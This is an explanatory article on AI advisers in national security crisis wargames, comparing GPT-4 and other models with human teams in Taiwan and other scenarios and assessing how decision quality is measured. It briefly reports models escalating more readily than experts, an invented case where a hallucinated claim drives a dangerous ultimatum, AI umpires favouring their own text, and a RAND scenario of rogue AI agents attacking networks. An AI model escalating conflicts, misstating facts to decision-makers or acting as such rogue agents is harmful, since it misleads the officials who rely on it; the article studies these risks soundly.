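# AI advisers in national security crisis wargames: when they improve human decisions

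## What an AI adviser in a crisis wargame does, and how a better decision is judged

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and then face the consequences. The modern form dates from the 1820s, when the von Reiswitzes, a Prussian father and son, wrote rules for manoeuvring troops on a map and the chief of the Prussian general staff recommended them to the whole army. Governments now use wargames to simulate political crises as well as battles, with officials, officers or analysts playing a president's advisers. Since 2023, some of these games have included an AI adviser, which gives the players information, options or criticism but leaves the decision to them. The adviser is usually a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

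### Wargames and the people they simulate

Some wargames give players practice in making decisions, while others give a sponsor information about how a situation might unfold. In a seminar game, a small group of experts debates an open question, commits to an action and deals with the consequences. A headquarters staff may instead use a wargame to test a course of action, which is a proposed plan stating who does what, where, when and why. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes such tests as probably the most common form of wargame in defence. "Tabletop exercise" is a looser term for talking through a scenario without moving troops or equipment.

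The handbook's definition requires that players' decisions shape what happens next. Many exercises only partly meet it because the organisers write the second half of the crisis in advance. In the US–China game that Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran with national security experts for *Human vs. Machine*, the first move did not affect the briefing for the second. A fixed script makes teams easy to compare, but it also means that later events in the game don't depend on whether a team chose well.

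Several of the best-documented games imitate the US National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign, military and domestic policy related to national security. Under President Trump's memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (White House, January 2025), the president chairs the council. Its members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and energy, the attorney general and the national security advisor. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the intelligence agencies attend without a vote.

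Much of the work happens at lower levels. The Principals Committee is the cabinet-level forum, chaired by the national security advisor. The Deputies Committee includes the second-in-command of each department, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and deputy intelligence chiefs as non-voting advisers. It checks that an issue is ready for decision before it goes to a higher level. Below the deputies, officials at about assistant-secretary level draft the options.

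A White House staff serves all these tiers. Its duties under the memorandum are to gather the facts, consider a full range of views and options, and assess the prospects, risks, costs and implications of each. These duties are close to a job description for an AI adviser. They also offer a standard for judging a decision process when nobody knows the right answer. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) puts the staff at fewer than 50 policy experts in June 2025, compared with roughly 100 to 200 under earlier administrations. Curlee is a critic whom the White House dismissed from the NSC in April 2025. Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the White House later began hiring again. A smaller staff leaves more gaps for an AI adviser to fill and fewer people to catch its mistakes, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

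### One turn of a game

A crisis game proceeds in turns. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game at George Mason University in Virginia, in which nine people played the Deputies Committee over three turns. Each turn lasted about 40 minutes, with ten for questionnaires and thirty for discussion.

In the first turn, the players learned that a US destroyer had broken down near the Taiwan Strait, Chinese vessels had surrounded it, and gunfire from one of them had turned back a rescue helicopter. Each deputy ranked seven goals, such as protecting US personnel, protecting Taiwan and preventing a wider war, and noted a preferred response. After the group argued, the deputy national security advisor recorded a joint recommendation and selected from 21 possible responses, which included doing nothing, diplomacy, sanctions, cyberattacks and a strategic nuclear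 strike. Each deputy also reported whether the discussion had changed their mind.

The Americans ordered their carrier group to reach the destroyer, using lethal force only as a last resort. A separate team playing China responded by demanding that the United States leave the area and moving warships to block trade routes supplying Tokyo and Manila. This response opened turn two. Halfway through the second and third turns, the organisers introduced new intelligence. They assumed that the president accepted every recommendation and that the agencies carried it out faithfully, which leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real crisis.

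Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. Rigid adjudication uses rules and data, free adjudication relies on an umpire's professional judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication starts with the rules but lets the umpire overrule them. Players and umpires can also agree on an outcome.

### Where AI enters the game

Players consult an AI adviser before they make their joint recommendation. A player asks it for a summary, a draft or a criticism, and the player still decides. Officers often call this human-AI teaming, which means that people and an AI system each do part of the same task.

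AI can also act as a player. In the George Mason game, OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model from 2023, played all nine deputies in a parallel version of the crisis. In model-only games, AI models play every side. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games produce data about language models but little evidence about human judgement, which is what wargames exist to study. The results are still relevant to AI advisers. Models in such games have often been quick to escalate, meaning to move to a more dangerous level of conflict, such as from sanctions to force. A model that tends to escalate as a player may also recommend escalation as an adviser, though these games don't show whether people would follow its advice.

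An AI can also play the enemy, as in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), where an off-the-shelf system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. Worman and Rooney (2025), who work on gaming at the research organisation RAND, warn that an AI impersonating an adversary's leader risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". Their concern also applies to AI advisers, because predicting how Beijing or Moscow will react is a limited form of the same impersonation.

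Umpires use AI to speed up adjudication. At the US Army War College, instructors decided the results of large battles and a language model filled in the damage assessments, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). In some exercises, AI is the crisis itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which rogue AI agents attack the world's computer networks.

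These roles can interfere with one another. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre used AI in all aspects of a single game in November 2025 (*From Strategy to Code*, 2025). That is a sensible way to find practical problems, but it makes it hard to tell which use of AI caused which effect. A more serious problem arises if one model both drafts a team's plan and rules on whether the plan succeeds. AI judges tend to favour their own text, according to earlier research reviewed in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), so such a game could make the adviser look better than it is.

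### Five ways an adviser could help

An adviser could improve a decision in at least five ways:

1. More options. It proposes courses of action that nobody at the table had raised.
2. A faster first draft. It turns notes into a plan or memo in minutes, and people spend the time saved on correcting and deciding.
3. Catching what the staff missed. It checks a plan against the briefing papers and flags a gap, such as an evacuation that nobody has arranged.
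4. Rehearsing more consequences. It works through how an enemy, an ally or a market might respond to several plans, where a tired staff might manage only the favourite.
5. Challenging the group's assumptions. It argues against the preferred plan, a practice that militaries call red teaming.

The George Mason game gives a small example of the first and third. GPT-4 listed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public messaging that the human deputies had not considered. In the debrief, the deputies told the organisers that if a staff member or an AI assistant had raised these suggestions, they would probably have considered them, and often adopted them.

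Such omissions also happen in real crises. Curlee writes that when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, it had neither arranged charter flights nor advised Americans in the region to leave. Curlee also reports that the Joint Chiefs had warned Trump beforehand that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipments, but the campaign still began without clear planning for a closure. This limits what any adviser can achieve. The president had already been warned, so more options or longer lists of consequences would not obviously have changed anything.

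### What experts expected in 2024

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held a workshop on the question before most of the evidence existed. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, took technology and regional experts through an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant. Nobody used a working system, so the conclusions are informed guesses.

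Chivvis and Kavanagh's least expected guess was that AI might well slow commanders' decisions, although the Pentagon was promoting it as a way to speed them up. An assistant produces more material that somebody has to weigh and authenticate. Once the organisers offered courses of action with their likely consequences, the experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its answers with those of the specialists in the room. Fake video would cause further delay. The United States could lose the initiative as a result, but Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the delay might be worthwhile if the group spent the time on alternatives it would otherwise have skipped.

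The experts expected that AI could either reduce groupthink or make it worse. An assistant that criticises the favoured plan might break up a hasty consensus and make the group less attached to the first option raised. But people who trust the assistant too much might all adopt its view; one expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. This failure is usually called automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite evidence or one's own judgement that it is wrong. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. The experts' questions about the hypothetical assistant could have been ordinary prudence or the beginnings of aversion, and the workshop could not show which because it had no correct answer to judge the advice against.

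Chivvis and Kavanagh also doubted that AI would reduce misperception. Officials who believe that a rival has handed decisions to a machine may read a malfunction as a deliberate act. An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg offers some support for this concern. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. Chivvis and Kavanagh also forecast that the department that builds the assistant, most likely the Pentagon because it has the money, could gain influence in the debate, and that officials' training and prior experience with the system could determine whether it helps or harms.

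### Yardsticks, and how each can mislead

To test whether AI advisers improve decisions, researchers need a measure of a good decision. A simulated crisis rarely provides one, so they use substitutes. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, deliberately designed their crisis so that no choice, including inaction, was best.

Time is the easiest measure to record, but the result depends heavily on when the clock stops. Stopping it at the first draft leaves out the time people spend checking the adviser's work. Deciding early can also mean deciding before useful intelligence arrives.

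The number of options is a similarly flawed measure. A language model can write ten options as easily as three, and several may be the same idea in different words. More options also leave less time to discuss each one: with ten options, a thirty-minute discussion allows three minutes for each.

Expert markers can correct for padding by judging what share of the options is workable, which requires that the forces exist, can arrive in time and can legally act. The main weakness of this measure is that a workable plan can still be a very bad one. It also rewards caution, since a list of three safe but useless options scores 100 per cent, and the score depends on who the markers are and whether they know which plans came from a machine.

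The outcome of the game is probably the weakest test of whether a decision was better. China backed down against the human deputies at George Mason but seized two of Taiwan's outlying islands when it faced GPT-4. However, Americans played China, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the China players were not fully separated from the human team's discussions. A single run is also weak evidence, because the same players might choose differently next time.

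Umpires also add noise to the results. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games and had AI umpires rule on each one twice, keeping the die rolls the same. When an umpire could only adjust the rulebook's difficulty score, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed between its two rulings. When it set the score itself, 14 to 16 per cent changed. These figures measure the umpires' consistency, not whether their rulings were right, but a team's success can clearly depend on the umpire.

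The remaining measure is the players' own ratings, which are easy to collect and good evidence of whether people would use a tool again. They are poor evidence of decision quality, since players who had an adviser cannot know what they would have decided without one. The George Mason deputies received no advice during play, so they had to guess how they would have treated it.

Each of these measures works better with a comparison group that plays the same crisis without the adviser, but such groups are scarce. Practitioners writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they had reviewed had too few control runs, and that games were usually run only a few times.

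### An invented case

Suppose a rival's coastguard seizes a cargo ship with 22 crew near a disputed reef, and two teams have an hour to advise the president. The team without an AI adviser takes 55 minutes and considers three options, and experts later judge two of them workable. It spends most of that time arguing about who ordered the seizure, until one player asks the intelligence staff and learns that the local captain probably acted alone. The team recommends a private message that lets the rival government release the ship without embarrassment.

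The other team asks a language model for a summary and has nine options within five minutes. Experts judge eight of them workable. But the summary contains a hallucination, a claim that the rival government ordered the seizure. Nothing in the briefing supports this claim, and all nine options depend on it. After 25 minutes the team recommends a public ultimatum backed by warships. The rival government had been looking for a way out of the crisis, but the ultimatum forces it to defend its captain.

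The team with the adviser was 30 minutes faster, considered three times as many options and had a higher share of workable ones. Its members would probably rate the adviser highly, because its summary was clear and they had no reason to doubt it. If the person playing the rival happens to back down, the team also does better on outcome. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the facts each team relied on against the briefing papers, and none of the five measures requires that.

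## Humans and AI playing the same crisis separately

The two teams in the invented case differed only in whether they had an adviser. In the earliest real comparisons, people and a language model made decisions separately, so nobody took advice from a model. These comparisons are still relevant to advisers because they show what people overlook that a model's output includes, and vice versa.

### The Taiwan Strait, played twice

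George Mason University's National Security Institute ran its game with the Mercatus Center on 14 December 2023, using a scenario adapted from Stanford's Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. Most of the human deputies had held government posts. A retired ambassador to the African Union played the deputy secretary of state, and a former Pentagon official for East Asia played the commander in the Indo-Pacific. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder, chaired the human committee and later co-wrote the report on it. GPT-4 received the same briefing and the job titles of the nine deputies it had to play, but no information about the people who held them. Institute staff played China and answered each American committee separately, so the two games could diverge.

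The scenario is set in 2026. Chinese aircraft have been entering Taiwan's air defence zone, Washington has promised the island better missiles, and China has rehearsed an invasion. The incident with the stranded destroyer follows.

In both games, China made the same demand to leave and the same move against the trade routes. The human deputies allowed lethal force as a last resort to reach the ship, but GPT-4 told the carrier group to fire only if the Chinese directly threatened it, to avoid starting a conflict, and to keep talking to its Chinese counterparts.

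By turn two the destroyer could sail again, but cyberattacks had cut off Taiwan's internet. Midway through, the players learned that China was behind the attacks and was jamming GPS at the mouth of the strait. The humans kept the carrier group in place and ordered a covert cyber operation against the jamming. They also threatened to put merchant ships under the American flag and escort them through, an idea that came from their memory of the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, when the US Navy escorted tankers in the Gulf. GPT-4 recommended stronger cyber defences for Taiwan, diplomatic pressure, sanctions on the Chinese commanders involved and limited trade restrictions, but never proposed that the navy keep the strait open.

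China then embargoed $145 billion of electronics exports to the United States, and someone disabled an American surveillance satellite with a laser. Halfway through turn three, Chinese army groups took up positions opposite Kinmen and Matsu, small Taiwanese-held islands near the mainland. The humans answered the embargo with much larger sanctions, started preparing the escorts, and warned that they would treat any attack on US forces, including satellites, as an act of war. GPT-4 recommended condemning China in international forums, finding other markets to soften the embargo, and tracking the debris from a satellite that China had shot down.

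GPT-4 and the human deputies reversed positions over Kinmen and Matsu. GPT-4 raised military readiness and recommended preparing a rapid response. The deputies judged the islands indefensible and did not authorise force to protect them. They told China only that seizing the islands would be a significant escalation and that the United States would fight for Taiwan's main island.

Against the humans, China backed down, pulling its troops away from the islands and reopening military communications. Against GPT-4, it took both islands and kept up its blockade, even though GPT-4's committee, unlike the human one, had prepared to defend them. Jaffer and Jones attribute this to reputation. After two turns of caution from GPT-4's United States, the China team had concluded that it would not fight, and GPT-4's change of tone came too late.

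### What each side missed

Besides the evacuation, aid and public-messaging plans already mentioned, GPT-4 proposed a counter-propaganda campaign that the humans had not considered. It called for evacuation and aid plans in turn one, while the destroyer was still stuck. In turn two it recommended preparing aid for Taiwan in case cyberattacks hit critical infrastructure, and a communication strategy to hold public support and counter misinformation. In turn three the organisers added new accounts pushing the hashtag #AmericaOutofTaiwan and American public pressure on Congress to ease tensions. The human committee's orders for that turn dealt with Beijing, the allies and the banks, but included nothing for the American public.

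The deputies said in the debrief that they would often have adopted such suggestions. This is the most useful finding in the game for anyone designing an adviser, and there is good reason to think it plausible. In a 1987 essay on war games, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him", which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes as a defence of structured analysis. But people can usually recognise a sensible idea once somebody else states it, and they can turn down a poor one in seconds, so an adviser can easily repair omissions. Catching a false statement about who ordered an attack takes far more work, because someone has to go back to the intelligence.

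Still, the deputies were guessing, and considering the list during play would have taken up some of their thirty minutes of discussion. GPT-4's list for the third turn had eleven items, two about space debris. The suggestions were also general. "Prepare contingency plans" doesn't specify which ships, which port or who pays, and Jaffer and Jones themselves describe the AI's good moves as fairly abstract. A printed checklist might have reminded the deputies just as well. The committee had no member responsible for humanitarian relief or public affairs, and no staff to draft options, so a real Deputies Committee would probably forget such things less often than the players did.

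GPT-4 also had gaps. In its diplomatic messages, it never told China what would happen if China continued. It did not draw on precedents like the Tanker War, and it showed no sign of having assessed whether the islands could be defended. It ranked the safety of American personnel first throughout, even after the destroyer was under way, while the humans shifted their priorities to access to the strait and a peaceful end to the crisis. An adviser that stays focused on the opening problem is worrying because a busy official may not think to ask whether the problem has changed.

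GPT-4 also left questions unanswered. In turn one it ranked goals for only four of the nine deputies and gave no preliminary recommendations for any of them. At the start of turn two it gave neither rankings nor recommendations. The staff did not ask again, to keep the game realistic, and in turn three they forgot to send the individual questionnaires. Jaffer and Jones see a reliability problem, though they allow that a limit on answer length might explain it. I would be less troubled by this in an adviser than in a model playing alone, since a person who gets half an answer can repeat the question.

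### How far one game can go

The contrast in outcomes is the easiest part of the story to repeat, but it is also the weakest evidence. The Americans on the China team may have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival reasons as they do. They read escorts and an "act of war" warning as signs of resolve and retreated. Officials in Beijing might have read the same signals as a reason to strike first. Replacing the Americans with an AI would not obviously help. When the same institute had ChatGPT play Russia in November 2025, Russia specialists found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin tends to be.

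The comparison is also affected by what the China team could see. It had partial access to the human committee's discussions but received only written recommendations from GPT-4. Hearing former officials talk themselves into a confrontation may have been more persuasive than any document. There was also only one human committee, and a different nine people might have played as carefully as GPT-4 did, so the results may reflect the personalities of its members rather than a general difference between humans and AI.

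Most of these objections don't affect the finding about omissions. GPT-4 had already recommended evacuation planning before the China team made its first move, so nothing that team did can explain the gap. It remains uncertain how typical these deputies were. The organisers proposed a follow-up in which two human committees would face each other, only one of them with an AI copilot. National Security Institute's *GMU Scalia Law School's NSI Cyber and Tech Center and the GMU* (2023), their first public summary, published a week after the game, quoted Jaffer on the "foibles of relying solely on an AI directed strategy". That is a fair reading of a game in which the AI had sole charge, but it leaves open how useful the same model would be as an assistant.

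### 214 experts and three models

Lamparth and colleagues, whose game also came out of the Hoover initiative, recruited enough human teams to show how much they vary. The final version of their paper, from 3 October 2024, covers 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Many citations give 107 experts in 21 teams because the earlier manuscript covered only that first group, as did the conference paper, which was published later, on 16 October. The simulated players in the final version still take their backgrounds from the first 107 people.

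Their crisis also involves a carrier group near Taiwan, but adds an AI-enabled defence system that can pick targets and fire by itself. In move one, each team recommended when the ships could shoot and how much to leave to the system. The researchers varied the system's accuracy (70 to 85 per cent, or 95 to 99) and the crew's training. By move two, the system has killed Chinese fishermen, and China either calls for calm or moves to take control of Taiwan's airspace. Across the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions.

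A single model wrote a conversation among six officials, about 1,050 words for each move, and then picked the team's actions. The researchers tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o from 2024. They counted a model as matching the experts on an action if there was no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose it. GPT-3.5 matched on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With the first 107 experts, GPT-3.5 had matched on 13 and GPT-4 on 8. More data normally makes real differences easier to detect, so the rise suggests that some of the early gaps came from the small human sample.

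The oldest model comes out on top in these counts, but it also recommended firing on Chinese vessels in 23 more games per 100 than either of its successors, and a military draft in 52 more games per 100 than GPT-4. Someone using an AI adviser cares far more about those rare, consequential choices than about agreement on diplomacy, so the counts are not a sound ranking of the models.

The models responded even more strangely to instructions. The president in the scenario sets three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. Including those priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and made GPT-4 recommend "hold fire" options less often. Both changes make some sense if the models gave the first priority heavy weight and the third almost none, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

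The models also chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, when they wrote out a discussion before deciding than when they answered directly. The discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression and took GPT-4o past it. This measure of aggression is crude, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels are subjective. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, and even gathering foreign intelligence counts as aggressive.

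The simulated conversations were poor. Officials spoke about once each, stated a preference and agreed with one another, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". It persisted even when they told the model that the players had to argue. Describing every official on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to what the team chose. I would worry about this result most when using a model as an adviser. A staff that asks one model to speak for the State Department, then the Pentagon, then the Treasury may believe it has heard three opinions when it has heard only one. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers expected better ones to hold better discussions.

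People have often simplified the Stanford result. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models playing both sides of nuclear crises, summarises it as models being "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues reported something narrower in the conference version: the models were more willing to escalate in the first move, with no clear pattern in the second. Even this differs from the George Mason result, where GPT-4 was more cautious than the humans in a closely related scenario. The difference may arise partly because George Mason asked for open-ended recommendations, while Stanford offered a fixed menu of options after a scripted conversation. George Mason also compared GPT-4 with only one human committee, which was rather hawkish. Nobody has run the two set-ups side by side, so the safest conclusion is that whether a model is more aggressive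 than people depends on the model, the prompt and the people.

### Business students and six newer models

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on four exercises that American universities had run with MBA students, in partnership with the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank. Three were geopolitical, covering the Middle East, the US–China–Taiwan dispute and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played a government or an organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. After hearing the results they chose again, except in the wildfire exercise, which had a single round.

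The researchers gave the same materials to six chat models, all released between November 2025 and February 2026. The table shows how often each model picked exactly the same option as the students.

| Model | Same choice, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
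| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

A model choosing at random from three to six options would agree with the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Most of the models did clearly better than that in round one, but none did in round two.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. Their method suggests a simpler explanation. They prompted each model to decide both rounds at once, for every country, so the models could not respond to the round-one results, which the students had discussed before round two. The round-two figures therefore give little evidence about whether these models can follow a changing crisis, a question raised by GPT-4's fixed priorities at George Mason.

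Both students and models tended to choose more severe actions in the second round. Agreement was highest on the wildfire, where all players want the fire out, and lowest on the Arctic, where their interests conflict. Agreement among the six models was only slightly higher than agreement among the models and students together.

The researchers also had GPT-4o label the reasons the models gave. Roughly a third of the explanations appealed mainly to stability and de-escalation, and few relied on openly adversarial reasoning. The researchers worry that such models will represent power politics badly. However, the labeling instructions for "stability and de-escalation" also cover deterrence and the balance of power, so that category probably includes some arguments based on power politics. MBA students are bright novices at statecraft, so a model that matches them has not shown that it is good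 at it.

### When a second opinion adds something

Without a right answer to compare against, how often an AI agrees with people does not show how good its advice is. An adviser that always agreed with its user would be worthless. An adviser's value depends on whether it makes different mistakes and overlooks different things than its user does.

The logic is easiest to see when answers can be right or wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI system that passes some of its cases to a person. The "opportunity" is the cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and the "risk" is the cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong. The roles swap when the AI advises and the person decides. Suppose the person gets a share *h* of decisions wrong, the adviser gets a share *a* wrong, and both are wrong on a share *b*. The adviser can then correct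 at most *h − b* of the decisions and turn at most *a − b* from right to wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI adviser each get 30 out of 100 decisions wrong. If they are wrong on the same 30, the adviser cannot correct any of the person's mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 9 decisions, so the adviser could correct about 21 of the person's mistakes and introduce about 21 new ones. If their errors never overlap, it could correct all 30 and introduce 30 new ones. In each case, a person who always follows the advice still makes 30 mistakes. When their errors differ, the person can do better than that, but only by telling good advice from bad.

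*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related result mathematically. When the AI's information overlaps a good deal with the person's, the advised person outperforms both the unaided person and the AI only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. Below that range, advice does harm because people misuse it, and above it, letting the AI decide alone would be better. As the overlap grows, the range narrows from both ends and may disappear.

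*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models make positively correlated prediction errors. The correlation was strong on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and more modest on a set of social science studies. Prompts that told the model to be contrarian, correct for likely human errors or use different information did not reliably change this. So an official who tells an adviser to "challenge my assumptions" may get a fluent objection from a model prone to the same errors.

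Results from medicine are more encouraging, and there the cases have known correct diagnoses. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined the diagnoses of physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models had different strengths.

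Crisis games have no answer key, but looking at what each side left out can partly substitute for one, because people can say whether they would have wanted an option they hadn't thought of. By that test, the George Mason committee and GPT-4 complemented each other. GPT-4 contributed the evacuation and the public messaging, while the committee contributed the escorts, a threat that China believed, and the judgement that two small islands were not worth a promise the United States could not keep.

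## Crisis games in which players had an AI assistant or an AI opponent

In April 2025, six people played a crisis game in which each player, unlike the George Mason deputies, had an AI assistant throughout. The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation designed the game with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. Brennan, Grunspan and three colleagues described the game in the CIA's journal, in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025). All five work or have worked for one of the two organisations, so the people who built the system also judged it.

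Snow Globe is In-Q-Tel's open-source software for running wargames with language models. Earlier attempts at automation mostly dealt with games with a fixed menu of moves, according to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the system. In Snow Globe, a player can write any move in ordinary language, and a model determines what happens next. The software can also play an ally or an enemy, invent new events, or run a whole game without people. In the April game, it was used mainly as an adviser.

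### The trial run

Before the April game, the team held a trial at In-Q-Tel with a local copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model that runs on modest hardware without an outside company's servers. Its knowledge stopped in 2022. Several participants asked it about current events and real data as well as the game's fictional world, and it couldn't give them what they wanted. Some became frustrated, which affected their opinion of the whole exercise. Brennan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had led people to expect the model to work like a search engine.

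The trial's personalised assistants behaved much alike, even though the team had surveyed participants about the kind of assistant they wanted and built one for each of them. Weak survey questions and weak prompts may partly explain this. Brennan and colleagues also came to doubt that people can describe a useful assistant before they have seen what one can do.

For the April game, the team switched to GPT-4o, a much larger model, and wrote a user guide with clear instructions and sample prompts. It also replaced the personalised assistants with a fixed set. Players liked this version far better, but because the team made all these changes at once, it is unclear which mattered most.

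### Six players, six personas

Each player chose an assistant from six personas. A persona is a written description that the software adds to the model's instructions, so the same model can give advice with different leanings.

| Persona | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Pacifist | The least aggressive course of action |
| Aggressor | The most aggressive course of action |
| Tactician | Immediate problems and short-term results |
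| Strategist | Broad challenges and long-term results |
| Detail Oriented | Specific, detailed plans |
| Big Picture | Overall goals and priorities |

The players then worked with their assistants and with one another on a response to a geopolitical crisis among countries with invented names. The chat logs showed that players used the assistants in six ways: to understand the scenario, look up facts, get explanations of concepts and actors, compare courses of action, organize information, and write or polish recommendations. The mix of uses changed during the game. Most of these are ordinary tasks for a junior staff officer. None of the six categories covers challenging the group's own plan, although experts at the Carnegie workshop had thought that was one of the best uses for such an assistant.

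In the survey afterwards, players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team reach their goals, and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral. Everyone who answered agreed that it "seemed accurate".

These figures don't fit six respondents, because three-quarters of six is 4.5 people, and six whole-number ratings averaging 4.25 would have to add up to 25.5. They do fit four respondents, whose ratings would add up to 17. Brennan and colleagues do not state how many players answered, so four is only an inference. If it is right, "three-quarters" means three people. The two missing players might have agreed with them, or they might have skipped the survey because they had little good to say about the assistant.

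The result about new courses of action is still the most interesting one. It matches what the George Mason deputies predicted about themselves, and this time the players received the suggestions while they could still use them. But the survey did not establish whether the teams adopted the ideas or whether the ideas were any good, since a player could truthfully have answered yes about a bad idea that was new to them. No group played the same crisis without assistants, and nobody scored the decisions.

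The agreement about accuracy is weaker still. The assistants mixed real facts with details of the invented countries, and GPT-4o made up plausible details about those countries from very little background. Brennan and colleagues welcome this, describing good adjudication in an open-ended game as "hallucination with purpose". That makes sense for an umpire, who has to make things up. But the most important failure in an adviser is getting facts wrong, and the game could hardly catch it because there is often no fact about an invented country to get wrong. A fairer test would hide the true answers in the briefing papers and count how often the assistant contradicted them.

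### Long answers, good questions and built-in leanings

The assistants' answers ran from a single line to more than 1,000 words. The survey did not ask about length, but the players' behaviour suggested that long, detailed replies put them off, even when the content was useful. Brennan and colleagues recommend giving users sample prompts that produce shorter answers. Length matters more in a crisis than in most office work, because reading 1,000 words takes four or five minutes, and a committee with thirty minutes to talk cannot have nine people each doing that for every answer.

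One player, who had far more experience writing prompts than the other five, varied the type of prompt more, spent more effort refining the output, and was the only one to ask the assistant for its sources and reasoning. The others were generally receptive to its recommendations. One person's habits are weak evidence, but the difference suggests that designers could have the assistant give its sources every time, so that checking does not depend on users knowing to ask.

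The personas raise a harder problem because their influence on the advice can be difficult to notice. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it returned a detailed list of aggressive strategies, as expected. Another exchange was less obvious. A player asked the Tactician about Ukraine without requesting a short-term view, and the answer covered short-term and long-term considerations but ended by directing the player to Ukraine's immediate role. A reader could easily take such an answer as complete.

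The underlying model has biases too. In testing, Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser degree. A team that picked the Aggressor persona to hear arguments for force might have received arguments for negotiation instead. Brennan and colleagues found that larger models usually followed a persona more closely, and that writing the persona into the prompt gave much more control than choosing a different model.

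This seems to conflict with the Stanford result, in which Lamparth and colleagues made whole teams of simulated officials pacifists or aggressive sociopaths and saw no significant change in what the teams chose. The findings could both be right. Snow Globe's personas specify what kind of action the model should favour, while the Stanford descriptions gave it characters, and it had to work out what such people would do after talking to one another. The Snow Globe team also reports examples from chat logs, without a statistical test. Anyone who plans to use personas as a source of competing advice could first put one question to all six and check whether the plans differ in substance.

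Brennan and colleagues promised a second game with more complex scenarios, declassified documents and artificial streams of intelligence, but it does not appear to be public yet. Neither of the two articles about AI in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 2 (Extracts, June 2026)* is about a Snow Globe game.

### An assistant that never mentioned Taiwan

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army National Security Crisis exercise held on 1 July 2025 for officers training as Army strategists. The students wrote American policy positions in response to a Chinese cyberattack, with help from Donovan, an assistant made by Scale AI. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they were evidently willing to overrule it.

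Neither the students nor their AI adviser, Donovan, brought up Taiwan. The lead facilitator had noticed that student proposals kept leaving the island out once it faded from the news, so Donovan could have helped by reminding them of it.

The model did not consider Taiwan because nothing in the scenario papers mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this failure to the nature of language models and conclude that no amount of prompting would have helped. They argue that a model can only extend patterns from its training data, while a crisis calls for abductive reasoning, meaning inference about a situation without precedent.

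That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call anecdotal. Writing about conflict between the United States and China often discusses Taiwan, so the connection was not new. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report that anyone asked Donovan what the students' paper had left out, or why Beijing might have attacked when it did. A simpler explanation is that the assistant answered the question it was given, within the terms of the briefing. If so, one more question might have led it to make the connection, which a trial could easily test.

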